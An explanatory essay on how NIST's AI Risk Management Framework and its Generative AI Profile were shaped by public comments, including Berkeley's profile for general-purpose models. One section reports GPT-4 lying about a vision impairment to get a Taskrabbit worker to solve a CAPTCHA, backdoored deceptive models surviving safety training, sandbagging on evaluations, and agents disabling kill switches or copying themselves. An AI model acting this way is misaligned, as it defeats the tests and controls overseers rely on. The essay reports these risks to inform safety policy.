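Most of the edits made the sentence firmer or clearer. Removing "some" makes it apply whenever the condition holds. "The highest risk" was a poor trigger because every list of risks has a highest one, even if all of them are minor, whereas "unacceptable" sets a limit. NIST probably added "negative" because its definition of risk again included good outcomes. "Such as" turns the three conditions into examples, so an organization can stop for other reasons, and "significant" prevents a trivial harm from halting a project merely because it is about to happen.

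The change from "mitigated" to "managed", by contrast, loosened the wording. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but managing a risk, in the framework's own terms, can also mean transferring or accepting it. A company could read version 1.0 as allowing it to resume work after buying insurance, which would protect its finances but not people's lives. That reading is strained, since the risk has to be unacceptable to begin with, but the August wording did not allow it.

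The condition that work stop "in a safe manner" is sensible. Switching off a hospital's software in the middle of a shift might hurt patients, so the hospital would need a replacement ready. The pause is also meant to be temporary. NIST describes what has to happen before work can resume, and doesn't mention systems that should never exist.

### Where the sentence came from

The three April letters came less than four months before the August sentence. All three groups wanted catastrophic risk back in the text. FLI also asked for "clear guidance for deciding when an entity ought to stop" development, and suggested that a system exceeding the organization's tolerance should be improved until it fell within the limit. The August sentence likewise covers catastrophic risk, when to stop, and returning to work once the risk is lower.

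But most of them had appeared earlier in NIST's own texts. The concept paper included stopping development, and FLI's request closely followed its wording. The March draft had the rule about decommissioning a system whose risks an organization could not sufficiently address, and modest editing would turn that into a rule about ceasing work until the organization can sufficiently mitigate them. The August sentence shares no long run of words with any of the letters, whereas FLI's filing did share one with the concept paper.

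The best evidence that the letters influenced NIST is the word "catastrophic", which was in the concept paper, was missing from the March draft, and returned in the August draft after three organizations had asked for it. NIST received many other comments, and someone else may have made the same request, but the letters probably contributed. They are less likely to have prompted the instruction to stop. NIST adopted only part of the substance of the passage the groups wanted restored, leaving out the need to ensure the alignment of more powerful systems and the emphasis on aggregate risks.

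### How far it binds

The framework is voluntary, so a company can ignore the sentence without penalty. The more interesting case is a company that sincerely tries to follow it.

Such a company has to decide which risks are unacceptable, and where no outside rule applies, NIST asks only that its risk tolerance be "reasonable". Two developers might each estimate that their model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of helping someone cause a mass-casualty attack. If one has set its tolerance for such events at 1 in a million and the other at 1 in 1,000, the first would stop and the second would carry on, and both could say they stayed within a tolerance they considered reasonable.

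The second developer does have a problem with the text, because NIST gives the presence of catastrophic risks as an example of an unacceptable risk level. The developer would have to argue that a 1 in 10,000 chance is not a catastrophic risk that is "present". NIST defined neither "catastrophic" nor "present" in that section. On a literal reading, any chance above zero would count, and no developer of large models could continue. Almost nobody would accept that reading, so each company is left to set the threshold by its own judgment.

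NIST also conceded that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts where people have not worked out how to specify risk tolerances. It gave no example, but the most powerful general models would be a good one, since their worst outcomes have no track record from which to set a limit.

The sentence therefore constrains a company most when the company has already concluded in its own files that its system poses a catastrophic risk. Continuing after that would plainly contradict the framework, and if a law or contract referred to the AI RMF, a regulator or court could use the contradiction. A company that never investigated would have no such conclusion on file, which gives a cynical company a reason not to investigate.

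Its position in Part 1 also weakens the sentence, because that part explains the thinking behind the framework, while companies usually work from the lists of outcomes in Part 2. The closest entry there, Manage 1.1, calls for a decision on whether development or deployment should proceed, but connects that decision with whether the system achieves its intended purposes, which even a very dangerous system can do.

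In April, FLI again asked NIST to identify a class of risks that would call for extra safety measures or a full or partial ban. It argued that even a voluntary document could attach a "negative stigma" to applications in that class. NIST declined to identify such a class. FLI had also asked NIST to tell companies not to treat a system's benefits as offsetting its dangers, but NIST included a subcategory on weighing benefits against impacts in the August draft.

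### Berkeley's letter on the second draft

The Berkeley group wrote again on September 28. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) is 20 pages long and much friendlier than the April letter. It praises NIST for dropping the confusing division between "technical" and "socio-technical" characteristics that the group had criticized in April, and for discussing how hard it is to predict the failures of large pre-trained models. It quotes the stop-work sentence in full and asks NIST to keep it, again citing SP 800-30.

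They also proposed many edits. The main ones can be checked against version 1.0.

| Berkeley's request | Version 1.0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the stop-work sentence | Kept, with the edits described above | Adopted |
| Keep an opening statement that AI systems may have emergent properties | Missing from the executive summary, though an appendix mentions such properties | Partly adopted |
| Have organizations identify further beneficial uses | Map 1.1 includes "potentially beneficial uses" | Adopted |
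| Have organizations identify misuse and abuse cases | The Map function covers risks beyond intended use but has no subcategory for misuse cases | Partly adopted |
| Mention abuse and misuse in the text on security | Both words added in parentheses | Adopted |
| Write "purposes", so that nobody assumes a system has only one | Map 1.1 begins with "Intended purposes" | Adopted |
| Measure all identified risks, not just the most significant | Measurement starts with the most significant | Partly adopted |
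| Plan responses to all identified risks | Responses cover the high-priority risks | Declined |
| Require proof of safety before deployment, not after | The proof concerns the system "to be deployed" | Adopted |
| Reword the line on emergent risks | Reworded almost exactly as proposed | Adopted |

In August, NIST had written that organizations "will want to identify and track" emergent risks. The Berkeley group thought this might not be accurate, presumably because some organizations will not want to. They proposed "Organizations' risk management efforts will be enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks". NIST used these 13 words verbatim and changed "consider" to "considering" later in the sentence to fit, so Berkeley was almost certainly the source. The new sentence is more accurate but does not add any expectations for organizations.

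Berkeley wanted the Map function to have organizations look beyond a system's intended use, both for further benefits and for ways people could abuse it. NIST included the part about benefits in the function's first subcategory. A company that wrote a chemistry tutor would find a prompt there to think of other customers for the product, but it would have to infer from more general language that it should also consider people who might use the tutor to poison someone.

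The requests about "identified risks" concerned a change between NIST's two drafts. The March draft called for organizations to plan responses to all the risks they had listed, while the August draft covered only the most significant ones. The Berkeley group argued that fixing several lesser risks can be cheap and worthwhile, and that organizations should decide what to do about each risk instead of ignoring most of them. The change could also leave catastrophes out of the plans. If a company lists 40 risks and guesses that a disaster has a one in a million chance, the disaster may well rank 35th, and the company would not have to plan for it. In version 1.0, NIST restored the broader scope for measuring risks but not for responding to them.

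Berkeley found a related omission in the draft Playbook, NIST's online collection of suggested actions for each subcategory. Its text on assessing impacts mentioned only their likelihood, although the subcategory covered both likelihood and magnitude. A company that followed the Playbook alone would have overlooked rare events, however severe. The group also wanted a prompt about misspecified goals, asking what "unintended perverse or adverse behaviors" a system's objective could reward. Their example was a recommendation algorithm that serves extremist content because such content keeps people watching. Much of the rest of the letter offered NIST material from a guidance paper the group had published in June.

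### GovAI's requests

Schuett and Anderljung had made four main requests in April besides restoring the passage on catastrophe. NIST adopted a version of one.

They wanted "Misuse/Abuse" added to the characteristics that an organization should consider. They defined both as intentional, unlike accidents, with misuse committed by authorized users and abuse by unauthorized ones. A hospital employee who uses the triage software to look up a neighbor's illness is misusing it, and a hacker who breaks in to do the same is abusing it. As a more serious case, they cited research showing that software for discovering medicines could also identify new toxins. Misuse is not among the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in version 1.0. The two words NIST added to the section on security came from a much smaller request by Berkeley.

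GovAI also proposed a guiding principle called "Alignment with Human Values and Intentions". It noted that AI systems often find ways to earn a high reward that their designers did not intend. GovAI thought that aligning a system with the intentions of its users or operators was practical, while aligning it with human values would be harder to turn into concrete steps. This distinction would have made the principle easier for NIST to accept, but NIST declined it. The closest remark in the executive summary is that responsible practices can help align people's decisions about AI with "intended aim and values". The Manage function does cover switching off systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use, which would help with a misaligned system if someone noticed the problem in time.

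GovAI proposed internal audit to keep companies from adopting the framework superficially. An internal audit team works for the company but is independent of the people it checks, and reports on whether they are doing what they claim. Schuett and Anderljung worried about superficial adoption especially for unlikely but severe risks, where careless work goes unnoticed for years. NIST already encouraged organizations to evaluate from time to time whether the framework was helping them. It kept that advice in the second draft and in version 1.0 but did not name internal audit as the way to do it. A subcategory on involving independent assessors, or experts who were not a system's front-line developers, overlaps with GovAI's proposal but concerns the assessment of particular systems.

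The request on updates was more successful. GovAI suggested a fixed schedule, such as "every two years and as appropriate". In version 1.0, NIST promised regular reviews and expected one with formal input from the AI community "no later than 2028", five years after publication. Under GovAI's schedule, the first would have been due by January 2025. NIST did not say whether it chose the longer interval to give companies stability. That would have been a fair reason, since companies that have just built procedures around a document do not want a new one. NIST began its revision before the 2028 deadline. It also promised to review comments twice a year for the Playbook, which is easier to change.

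GovAI also made smaller suggestions. It proposed adding curated incident databases to the sources for estimating likelihood, and "optionality", the extent to which people can choose not to be subject to a system, to the criteria for ranking risks. NIST did not adopt either. GovAI also thought that the risks of particular kinds of model, such as language models, belonged in profiles and not in the main framework, and NIST later wrote a profile for generative AI.

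### Companies and civil liberties groups

Commenters from business had other concerns. Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade annotated both drafts in detail. On the second, he suggested explaining that an organization can sometimes take on more risk in pursuit of a business goal "or other good". He also asked NIST to clarify that many measurements would not apply to every system. A self-driving truck, for instance, is unlikely to need regular privacy reviews. These points are reasonable for low-risk uses, but they are in tension with the safety groups' wish to have organizations examine everything they can identify.

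NIST had already moved in this direction, either on its own initiative or at someone else's request. Between March and August it added "pro-innovation" to the first attribute on its list for the framework and warned that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive. In version 1.0 it wrote that systems which interact only with other computers and learn from non-sensitive data may deserve a lower initial priority. But it also softened its general statement on low-risk systems, from "suggest lower prioritization" in August to "may suggest potentially lower prioritization" in the final text.

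One of McClean's notes may explain why the stop-work sentence moved. Commenting on the risk tolerance section, where the sentence then stood, he wrote that prioritization "comes from risk measurement, not risk tolerance". Version 1.0 puts the sentence in a separate section on prioritization. NIST also seems to have followed his advice on describing risk metrics and on protecting the system itself as well as its data. Like most of Berkeley's successful edits, these made the text clearer without adding to anyone's duties.

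McClean did not fit the role of an industry lobbyist very well. He questioned NIST's inclusion of finding "new markets" among the benefits of mapping risks. He also said that most risk teams do not treat good outcomes as risks, an objection FLI had raised in January. In his notes on NIST's March draft, he warned that merging AI risks into a company's ordinary risk register would probably encourage the company to protect its own assets before users or the general public. Safety groups had been making the same argument about catastrophes since 2021. NIST kept the advice to integrate AI risk into the company's wider risk management.

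Amazon Web Services was more interested in consistency between standards and asked NIST for a new section on how the framework relates to the work of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), so that companies reading only the NIST document would know about ISO's work. Version 1.0 has no such section, though NIST promised to keep aligning its guidance with international standards and later published a table matching the framework's subcategories to an ISO standard.

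The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, thought the August draft gave too little power to the people AI systems affect. The draft assigned them a "consultative role", and the ACLU wanted them to be key decision-makers throughout a system's life. This was another way to address the problem of developers setting a risk tolerance for everyone else. FLI wanted NIST to mark some risks as unacceptable for everyone, whereas the ACLU wanted affected communities to have a say in the decision. NIST did neither in its sentence on stopping work, which left the organization building or using the system to decide when a risk is too high.

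## Guidance the Berkeley commenters wrote themselves

NIST also gave organizations little help in finding catastrophic risks. The Berkeley group had expected this and had already published a paper in 2022 with some of the missing instructions, which NIST could copy from. The group later wrote a full companion to the framework for developers of the largest AI models.

### Text that NIST could copy

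NIST had seemed open to covering catastrophic risk, both in its concept paper and at its workshops, but it wanted guidance that developers could act on. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that NIST did not have the resources to write this in depth, so they wrote it themselves in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022). They sorted the guidance under NIST's own functions and noted which subcategory each step could serve. When they revised the paper in February 2023, a month after NIST released version 1.0 of its framework, they observed that NIST still treated large-scale risks more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance.

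The group recommended text for version 1.0 only if it was clear, affordable, compatible with the risk procedures companies already used, and likely to stay useful for ten years. Each piece also had to stand alone, so that NIST could reject one and keep the rest.

Some of the Berkeley commenters' own ideas failed these tests. In 2021 they asked NIST to treat a system's generality as a factor in its trustworthiness, but in 2022 they wrote that this might need more research first. They said the same about measuring whether a system's objectives match its designers' intentions and how much it could improve itself. All three topics were still on their list for future work in January 2025. It is hard to blame NIST for leaving generality out when its proposers had not produced guidance that met their own standard more than three years later.

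### Finding misuses

The paper's first piece of guidance covers uses the developer did not intend. The makers of a chemistry homework tutor, for example, would apply it roughly as follows.

Under Map, the team lists other beneficial uses, perhaps by brainstorming or looking at what competitors' customers do, and lists misuse cases with help from the security staff. For each misuse, it records whether someone would be attacking the tutor, such as a student who tricks it into revealing other users' questions, or using the tutor to attack someone else, such as a poisoner who asks it for recipes. The team then enters these cases in the company's ordinary risk files. Under Manage, the company considers which uses to forbid or treat as high-risk, and tells its customers.

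The Berkeley commenters wanted companies to look for misuses at every major stage, from planning to retirement, and at least once a year. They counted accidents as misuse, whereas GovAI had limited the word to intentional acts. The broader definition is more practical for engineers because one safeguard often covers accidents and intentional acts. For example, software that rejects an impossible drug dose prevents both a nurse's mistake and a deliberate overdose.

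The group also wrote guidance on human rights and reporting. They turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions for developers, such as how someone could use a system for surveillance. They argued that preventing catastrophes is partly a matter of fairness, because catastrophes often harm disadvantaged people most. For reporting, they asked developers to tell customers and other outsiders about risk factors but leave out details that would help an attacker.

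### Rating a catastrophe

Barrett and colleagues began their guidance on catastrophic risk by telling developers not to focus only on the most likely scenarios, and not to drop a scenario because they cannot yet estimate its probability or size. For very powerful or general systems, they suggested asking whether any answer would change if the developer looked beyond the next year. They also suggested deciding in advance which events would reopen the assessment, such as a safeguard failing or much more powerful AI arriving earlier than expected.

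The company then rates the size of each possible impact on a five-level scale. The group took the scale from SP 800-30, the 2012 NIST guide it had cited in its April comments.

| Rating | Effect on the organization, individuals or society | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Negligible | A chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a library |
| Low | Limited: minor damage, loss or injury | A scheduling program fails and slows a clinic for an afternoon |
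| Moderate | Serious: significant damage or loss, or injuries that do not threaten life | Faulty dosing advice makes several patients sick for a week |
| High | Severe or catastrophic: major damage or loss, death, or an organization unable to do one of its main jobs | Triage software ranks a heart attack as minor and the patient dies |
| Very high | Several severe or catastrophic effects | One flawed model controls power grids in many cities, and all of them fail together |

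The group widened the scale to cover society as a whole and added a list of factors that could lead to catastrophe, including failures that affect several critical services at once, bias across much of a population, a badly specified goal, and the potential for many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one.

These factors make the scale easier to use, because a developer can look for them in a system that has never caused an accident. But they do not distinguish one large model from another. The guidance gave any cutting-edge large language model as an example of a system with many high-impact uses, so every such model has at least one factor.

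The scale also stops too early to distinguish between some very severe risks. Suppose a company sees a 1 in 100 chance of a grid failure that would kill 500 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic that would kill a million. Both would probably rate "very high", although the expected deaths are 5 and 100. For general-purpose systems, the commenters suggested following the rating with a numerical estimate, such as expected deaths, which would show the difference. They made this step optional and acknowledged its limitations.

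### A profile for a few developers

The group also asked NIST to write a profile for general-purpose AI, and argued that it would cost most companies little. They sorted AI systems into a few large general models, products built on those models, and many small single-purpose systems. The few developers of the large models would do most of the work, and the small systems would be exempt. They cited NIST's cybersecurity profile on ransomware, which also applies across industries, as a precedent.

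Berkeley published its profile in 2023, before NIST published its first one, on generative AI, in 2024. The updated Berkeley version from January 2025, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), is mainly for developers of the largest models. It covers developers who release a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) for anyone to download. It also covers those who plan to keep a model inside the company, because anyone with access to the model can misuse it.

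They marked nine steps as high priority and called them the minimum for anyone using the profile.

| Step, in brief | AI RMF subcategory |
|---|---|
| Review all the other steps before each major decision to build or release a model | Manage 1.1 |
| Take on the risk work that your organization is best placed to do | Govern 2.1 |
| Set thresholds for unacceptable risk | Map 1.5 |
| Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, including help with weapons | Map 1.1 |
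| Judge whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm | Map 5.1 |
| Use red teams to look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses | Measure 1.1 |
| Track important risks that nobody can measure yet | Measure 1.1 and 3.2 |
| Apply controls, such as independent audits, throughout the model's life | Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Report risks to other developers, regulators and the public as appropriate | Govern 4.2 |

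Several of these steps come from requests that NIST had declined or weakened. The entry for Map 1.1 includes the misuse cases that NIST had left out of that subcategory. Under Govern 2.1, the Berkeley commenters suggested internal audit, which GovAI had unsuccessfully proposed to NIST. Researchers would be the first line of defense, a risk team the second and auditors the third. The last two would report to the board of directors so that the chief executive could not suppress their findings.

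The step on responsibility matters because many organizations may develop or use the same general model. A hospital that builds an appointment assistant on someone else's model knows its patients, so it should assess the risks of that use. But it cannot inspect the training data and probably has no weapons experts, so the model's developer is responsible for testing for weapons-related dangers.

Some of the controls are specific. For example, the guidance advises developers to increase computing power no more than about threefold between training stages and to test after each one, in the hope of catching a dangerous ability while it is still weak. A developer who wanted to use 27 times as much computing power would need three stages, at 3, 9 and 27 times the starting amount. If each stage were a separate model, the first two would add 12 units of computing to the last one's 27, or about 44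 percent. That is expensive at this scale, though a developer may want smaller versions anyway to predict how the large one will perform.

### What Berkeley added in 2025

After version 1.0 of the profile, the Berkeley commenters expanded the guidance on four problems that make dangerous models harder to detect or contain.

The first of these was deception. They cited a test in which an early version of GPT-4 got a worker on Taskrabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Its testers had given it the goals of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down, but had not told it to lie. The commenters added that there is no obvious way to train out such a tendency. Anthropic researchers who deliberately built hidden deceptive behavior into models could not remove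 it with standard safety training.

Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could. A model that sandbags might give useless answers about pathogens during an evaluation and good ones after release. To do this on purpose, it needs some situational awareness, such as knowing whether it is being tested. The guidance lists both sandbagging and situational awareness as risks for developers to examine, which is sensible, but a developer who takes them seriously has less reason to trust the tests that several of the nine steps rely on.

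They also expanded the guidance on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters, and the company can no longer switch it off. They asked developers to follow NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or an equivalent, and referred them to five security levels from the research organization RAND. Some measures, especially at the highest level, still needed research and development.

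According to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, the Berkeley researchers planned to update their profile annually, and version 1.1 was the first update. The 2025 profile left agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions toward a goal with little supervision, mostly for later. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reported that six researchers, including five who had worked on version 1.1, published a separate profile for such systems in February 2026. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) credited the new profile with identifying real risks, such as agents that undermine oversight or copy themselves, but objected that its controls assume away the problem they address. An emergency stop, for instance, is of little use if the agent can disable it. The 2025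 profile had already warned that advanced systems might need special designs to keep them from getting around an off-switch.

### One dangerous model under both versions of Map 1.5

Map 1.5, the subcategory on risk tolerance, shows most clearly how far Berkeley went beyond NIST. Suppose a company wants to know whether its general model would help a novice make a biological weapon. It recruits 60 people without biology training and gives them a harmless task that needs similar skills. Thirty use only a search engine, and the other thirty also use the model. Three people in the first group produce a workable plan, compared with twelve in the second. The model has raised the success rate by 30 percentage points, from 10 to 40 percent.

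In the AI RMF, NIST calls for the organization to determine and document its risk tolerances. The company could do that with a memo that sets the largest legal loss it will accept and notes that its terms of service forbid weapons work. In the Playbook, NIST suggests setting a maximum tolerance above which the company will not deploy the system, but the company chooses the maximum. The subcategory does not require the company to compare the memo with the test result. The sentence about stopping work when catastrophic risks are present would be relevant, but NIST put it in Part 1, not in the list of outcomes.

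The Berkeley commenters quoted that sentence under Map 1.5, where a company working through the list would find it. They asked for policies that prevent "risks with substantial probability of inadequately mitigated significant, severe, or catastrophic outcomes". They also told developers to consider widely shared views of what is unacceptable to society, not only their own tolerance, so a memo about legal losses would not be enough. As one source for those views, they suggested a code of conduct from the G7 group of wealthy democracies, which rejects advanced AI that facilitates terrorism.

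Suppose the company therefore decides not to release any model that raises novices' success by more than 25 points, which rules out its current model. The commenters also suggested a margin of safety between the threshold and the worst plausible failure, which would matter for a less dangerous model. If the measured rise were 12 points, but better prompting after release might add 10, the worst plausible rise would be 22. A 5-point margin would lower the limit to 20, so the company would hold the model back even though the measured rise was less than half the threshold. A margin is especially useful here because these tests are imprecise. With 30 people in each group, the true rise could easily be 10 points higher or lower than the measured one.

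The company might answer that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Suppose a filter blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

so the filter alone would be a poor defense. Closing the accounts of people who keep trying would help, but would not stop someone who had stolen the weights. If the company could not show that its safeguards were adequate, it would have to hold the model back, and under Manage 1.1 it would also have to reconsider whether to continue developing it.

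A company could still get around the Berkeley version by setting the threshold at 50 points, since the commenters gave no number, or by arguing that few people want to make a biological weapon and that the probability is therefore not "substantial". But it would have to justify this in terms of harm to the public, which is harder to defend in a written policy than a limit on its own losses.

### Evidence of use

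There is little evidence that anyone relies on this guidance. The 2023 revision of the first paper opens with a note for readers "referred to this document as an informative reference" under Map 1.1 or Map 5.1. The authors evidently expected NIST or someone else to refer readers to the paper, but the note does not establish that NIST did. The Berkeley guidance more clearly borrows from NIST, since the 2025 profile includes many actions from NIST's generative AI profile.

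The Berkeley team also tried the draft of version 1.1 on existing foundation models and published the results separately. Such a trial can show whether the steps are workable, but not whether they would have changed a developer's decision. Outsiders also lack much of the information they would need for a trial. Barrett and colleagues found that xAI, Elon Musk's company, had released its model Grok-1 in stages before publishing the weights, as they recommend, but they did not know what safety tests xAI had run first.

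Company adoption of the profile is hard to detect because the profile is based partly on what companies already did, including OpenAI's lists of forbidden uses and Anthropic's scaling policy. If a developer's practice matches the profile, the profile may have been based on that practice. Organizations that build large models commented on the drafts, but that does not commit them to anything.

The profile is voluntary, but the Berkeley commenters argue that voluntary guidance can become "soft law", meaning norms that people have reasons to follow without a legal duty. In 2022 they argued that an insurer or court might expect a developer to show reasonable use of NIST's guidance as evidence of due care, and that legislators sometimes make such guidance mandatory. They also thought shared norms would let a careful developer stay competitive, and that regulators could use the profile to judge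 how well a developer had followed good practice.

The argument about courts is weaker for Berkeley's profile than for the AI RMF, because a defendant could reply that a university wrote it and no agency endorsed it. Competition is also a problem, because a developer that skips the tests saves time and money, and the norm protects its careful rival only if customers, insurers or regulators notice the difference. The Berkeley team did not think voluntary standards were enough. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published in Tech Policy Press, they called for standards with criteria for unacceptable risk, and wanted governments to make them mandatory and give regulators the power and resources to enforce them.

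## The Generative AI Profile

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, among other tasks for federal agencies, directed NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video resembling the data they learned from. NIST published the companion in July 2024, six months before President Trump revoked the order. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) has the same title as the original framework, so people usually call the companion by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile.

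Biden also used the order to define a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that could perform well at tasks that seriously endanger security or public health. He gave three examples of such tasks: making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons easier for non-experts to obtain, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through "deception or obfuscation". The White House had therefore officially named loss of control as a danger six months before NIST published a draft.

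NIST planned to build the draft from the answers to a request for information and the work of its Generative AI Public Working Group, an online forum that anyone could join. The working group concentrated on governance, pre-release testing, incident disclosure, and content provenance (records of where a text or image came from). The final profile reflects this focus. NIST tagged about 70 of its 212 suggested actions as relevant to "information integrity", which mostly concerns false or untraceable content, and about 30 as relevant to CBRN weapons.

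### Red lines and military systems

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked NIST to recognize a class of unacceptable applications. *FLI Response to NIST* (February 2024) made that request more specific, asking NIST to set minimum red lines and encourage companies to add their own before each assessment. A project that crossed a line would have to be stopped or fixed. The lines would cover "material risks of catastrophic harm" as well as large-scale fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse material.

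FLI wanted companies to commit in advance because they might otherwise relax their standards once profits were at stake. Suppose a company decides in January not to release any model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If tests in June show that its new model can do this, and the launch has already been announced, the company has to break its own rule to go ahead. A company that waits until June to write its rule will probably find a reason to set the limit just above the test result.

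The proposal was weaker on what the red lines should be. Helping to make a nerve agent can work as a red line because a single case is bad enough. Any chatbot will sometimes produce a false story, so a red line for disinformation would need a numerical threshold, which FLI did not propose.

FLI also complained that developers could still set their own risk tolerance under the AI RMF. It proposed that NIST evaluate companies and award certificates to those that followed the framework. NIST did none of this, and in the final profile it suggested that organizations consult affected communities to identify unacceptable uses, which left the decision with the organizations.

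The executive order exempted most military and national security uses of AI. FLI thought NIST should write guidance for them anyway, at least as strict as the civilian guidance, because failures in these systems could be among the most catastrophic. It noted that NIST already wrote standards for detecting CBRN hazards and for protective equipment. It also argued that countries would struggle to agree on civilian standards while ignoring military AI, since the same general models can serve both purposes. It urged NIST to work with China on those standards. The closest action in the final profile is to involve national security professionals in civilian projects when a system may raise national security risks, which does not extend NIST's guidance to military projects.

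FLI also asked to change "and" to "or" in the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Under the order, a model had to be large and general *and* show, or be easily modified to show, dangerous abilities. With "or", a 5-billion-parameter model trained only on virus genomes would count if it could help someone design a pathogen, although it is neither very large nor general. So would a 70-billion-parameter writing assistant that had shown no dangerous ability. FLI accepted the second result, arguing that general models often have abilities nobody has noticed yet.

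The Berkeley group asked for much less. In *Response to NIST Request for Information*, Barrett, Newman, Nonnecke and two colleagues (2024) referred NIST to the group's own 100-page profile, which calls for thresholds, but they set out no red lines in the filing itself. They spent much of it on subjects they thought the working group had neglected. One was sexual deepfakes, where they cited an estimate that pornography made up 98 percent of deepfake videos online and that 99 percent of the people targeted were women. Another was the release of model weights. They recommended that developers who plan to publish a model's weights first offer it under controlled access, and publish only if no substantial harm appears over a long enough period. This comes fairly close to a conditional red line, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

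### Twelve risks in alphabetical order

NIST released its draft on April 29, 2024, and the Federal Register notice set a June 2 deadline for public comments. The draft centered on a list of twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. According to AgencyIQ's *What life sciences companies need to know about NIST's new AI guidance*, NIST asked for comments on the list, so commenters could propose additions.

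| Draft, April 2024 | Final, July 2024 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information | CBRN Information or Capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | Same | False answers given with confidence |
| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Threats, incitement, advice on self-harm |
| Data Privacy | Same | Leaks of personal information |
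| Environmental | Environmental Impacts | Energy use and carbon emissions |
| Human-AI Configuration | Same | People trusting or relating to AI systems in unhealthy ways |
| Information Integrity | Same | False or misleading content on a large scale |
| Information Security | Same | AI-assisted hacking, and attacks on AI systems |
| Intellectual Property | Same | Copying of protected works |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Same | Sexual images of children or non-consenting adults |
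| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Discrimination, and outputs that are too uniform |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Same | Untraceable data or software from suppliers |

CBRN comes first only because the list is alphabetical. NIST did not rank the twelve risks by severity or likelihood.

In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues at GovAI (2024) proposed that NIST group the risks to show who could act on them. They offered three ways to do this. Sorting by stage separates risks that arise in design and training from those that arise in use or after years of use. Sorting by input assigns each risk to data, algorithms or computing power. Sorting by actor separates malicious users, well-meaning users and the wider industry. Under these schemes, CBRN risks fall under use, data and malicious users, so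 a company would look for a remedy in filters, its choice of training data or customer identity checks.

The GovAI researchers also found entries that were not really risks. They regarded the value chain as a "risk driver", since badly vetted data does harm only by causing some other failure, such as bias. The Information Security entry combined a danger (AI-assisted hacking) with a missing safeguard (poor protection of model weights). The researchers wanted less overlap between entries in general, so that a company could make one person accountable for each risk.

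In the final profile, NIST added a footnote with one possible way to group the risks, into malfunctions, misuse by people, and effects on society. The grouping resembles GovAI's sorting by actor, but NIST credited an international scientific report on AI safety published by the British government. Chloe Autio, who helped write the profile, said the team had carefully separated the risks to avoid overlap, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Says Risk Management is Central to Generative AI Adoption*. Even so, data privacy appears in all three of the footnote's groups.

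The draft was also very long. Hogan Lovells' *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance on AI* (2024) counted more than 400 possible actions. NIST had marked some parts as "foundational", but Murray and colleagues found that this still left several hundred foundational actions. They asked NIST to label each action as core or not, and to sort actions by how mature a company had to be to carry them out. NIST instead cut the list roughly in half and did not label the remaining actions.

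### Biological weapons: information or capabilities

NIST's draft already listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a risk, but safety groups disagreed with how it described the danger. The draft defined it as "lowered barriers to entry or eased access to materially nefarious information" about such weapons.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC*, from June 2024, describes this definition as both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because it would cover general facts about anthrax, which is a natural disease as well as a weapon. It is too narrow because the worst dangers may have little to do with information. A robotic laboratory could assemble a virus without human help and without giving anyone information, and a model could patiently tutor a novice through failed experiments, teaching practical skill that no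 document contains.

The center wanted NIST to rename the category "CBRN Capabilities" and define it by harm on a societal scale. It also wanted a separate entry for each of the four hazards, because they call for different precautions and AI design tools are advancing much faster in biology than in nuclear physics. Organizations with limited staff would then start with two biological dangers: AI helping people bring back extinct or laboratory-only viruses that could start a pandemic, and AI helping them create new ones.

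| Subject | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "CBRN Information" | "CBRN Information or Capabilities" |
| What the user gains | "materially nefarious information" | "materially nefarious information or design capabilities" |
| How | "eased access to" | "eased access to or synthesis of" |
| Other hazards covered | "other dangerous biological materials" | "other dangerous materials or agents" |
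| AI tools for designing molecules | Could create new hazards, "posing risks to society or national security" | "it will be important to assess their potential to be used for harm" |
| Monitoring | "should be carefully monitored" | Assessments "would be enhanced by monitoring" |

NIST probably added "capabilities" to the name of its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) entry in response to Johns Hopkins, although other commenters may have made the same point. It seems to have settled on the name late, because the tags on two actions read "CBRN Information and Capability". The change dealt with only half of the complaint, since the name kept "information" and general facts about anthrax may still count. Johns Hopkins had also criticized the phrase about other hazards for grouping a chemical that causes an allergic reaction with a pandemic virus, but NIST made the phrase broader.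 NIST kept the four hazards in one entry and softened its warnings about design tools and monitoring.

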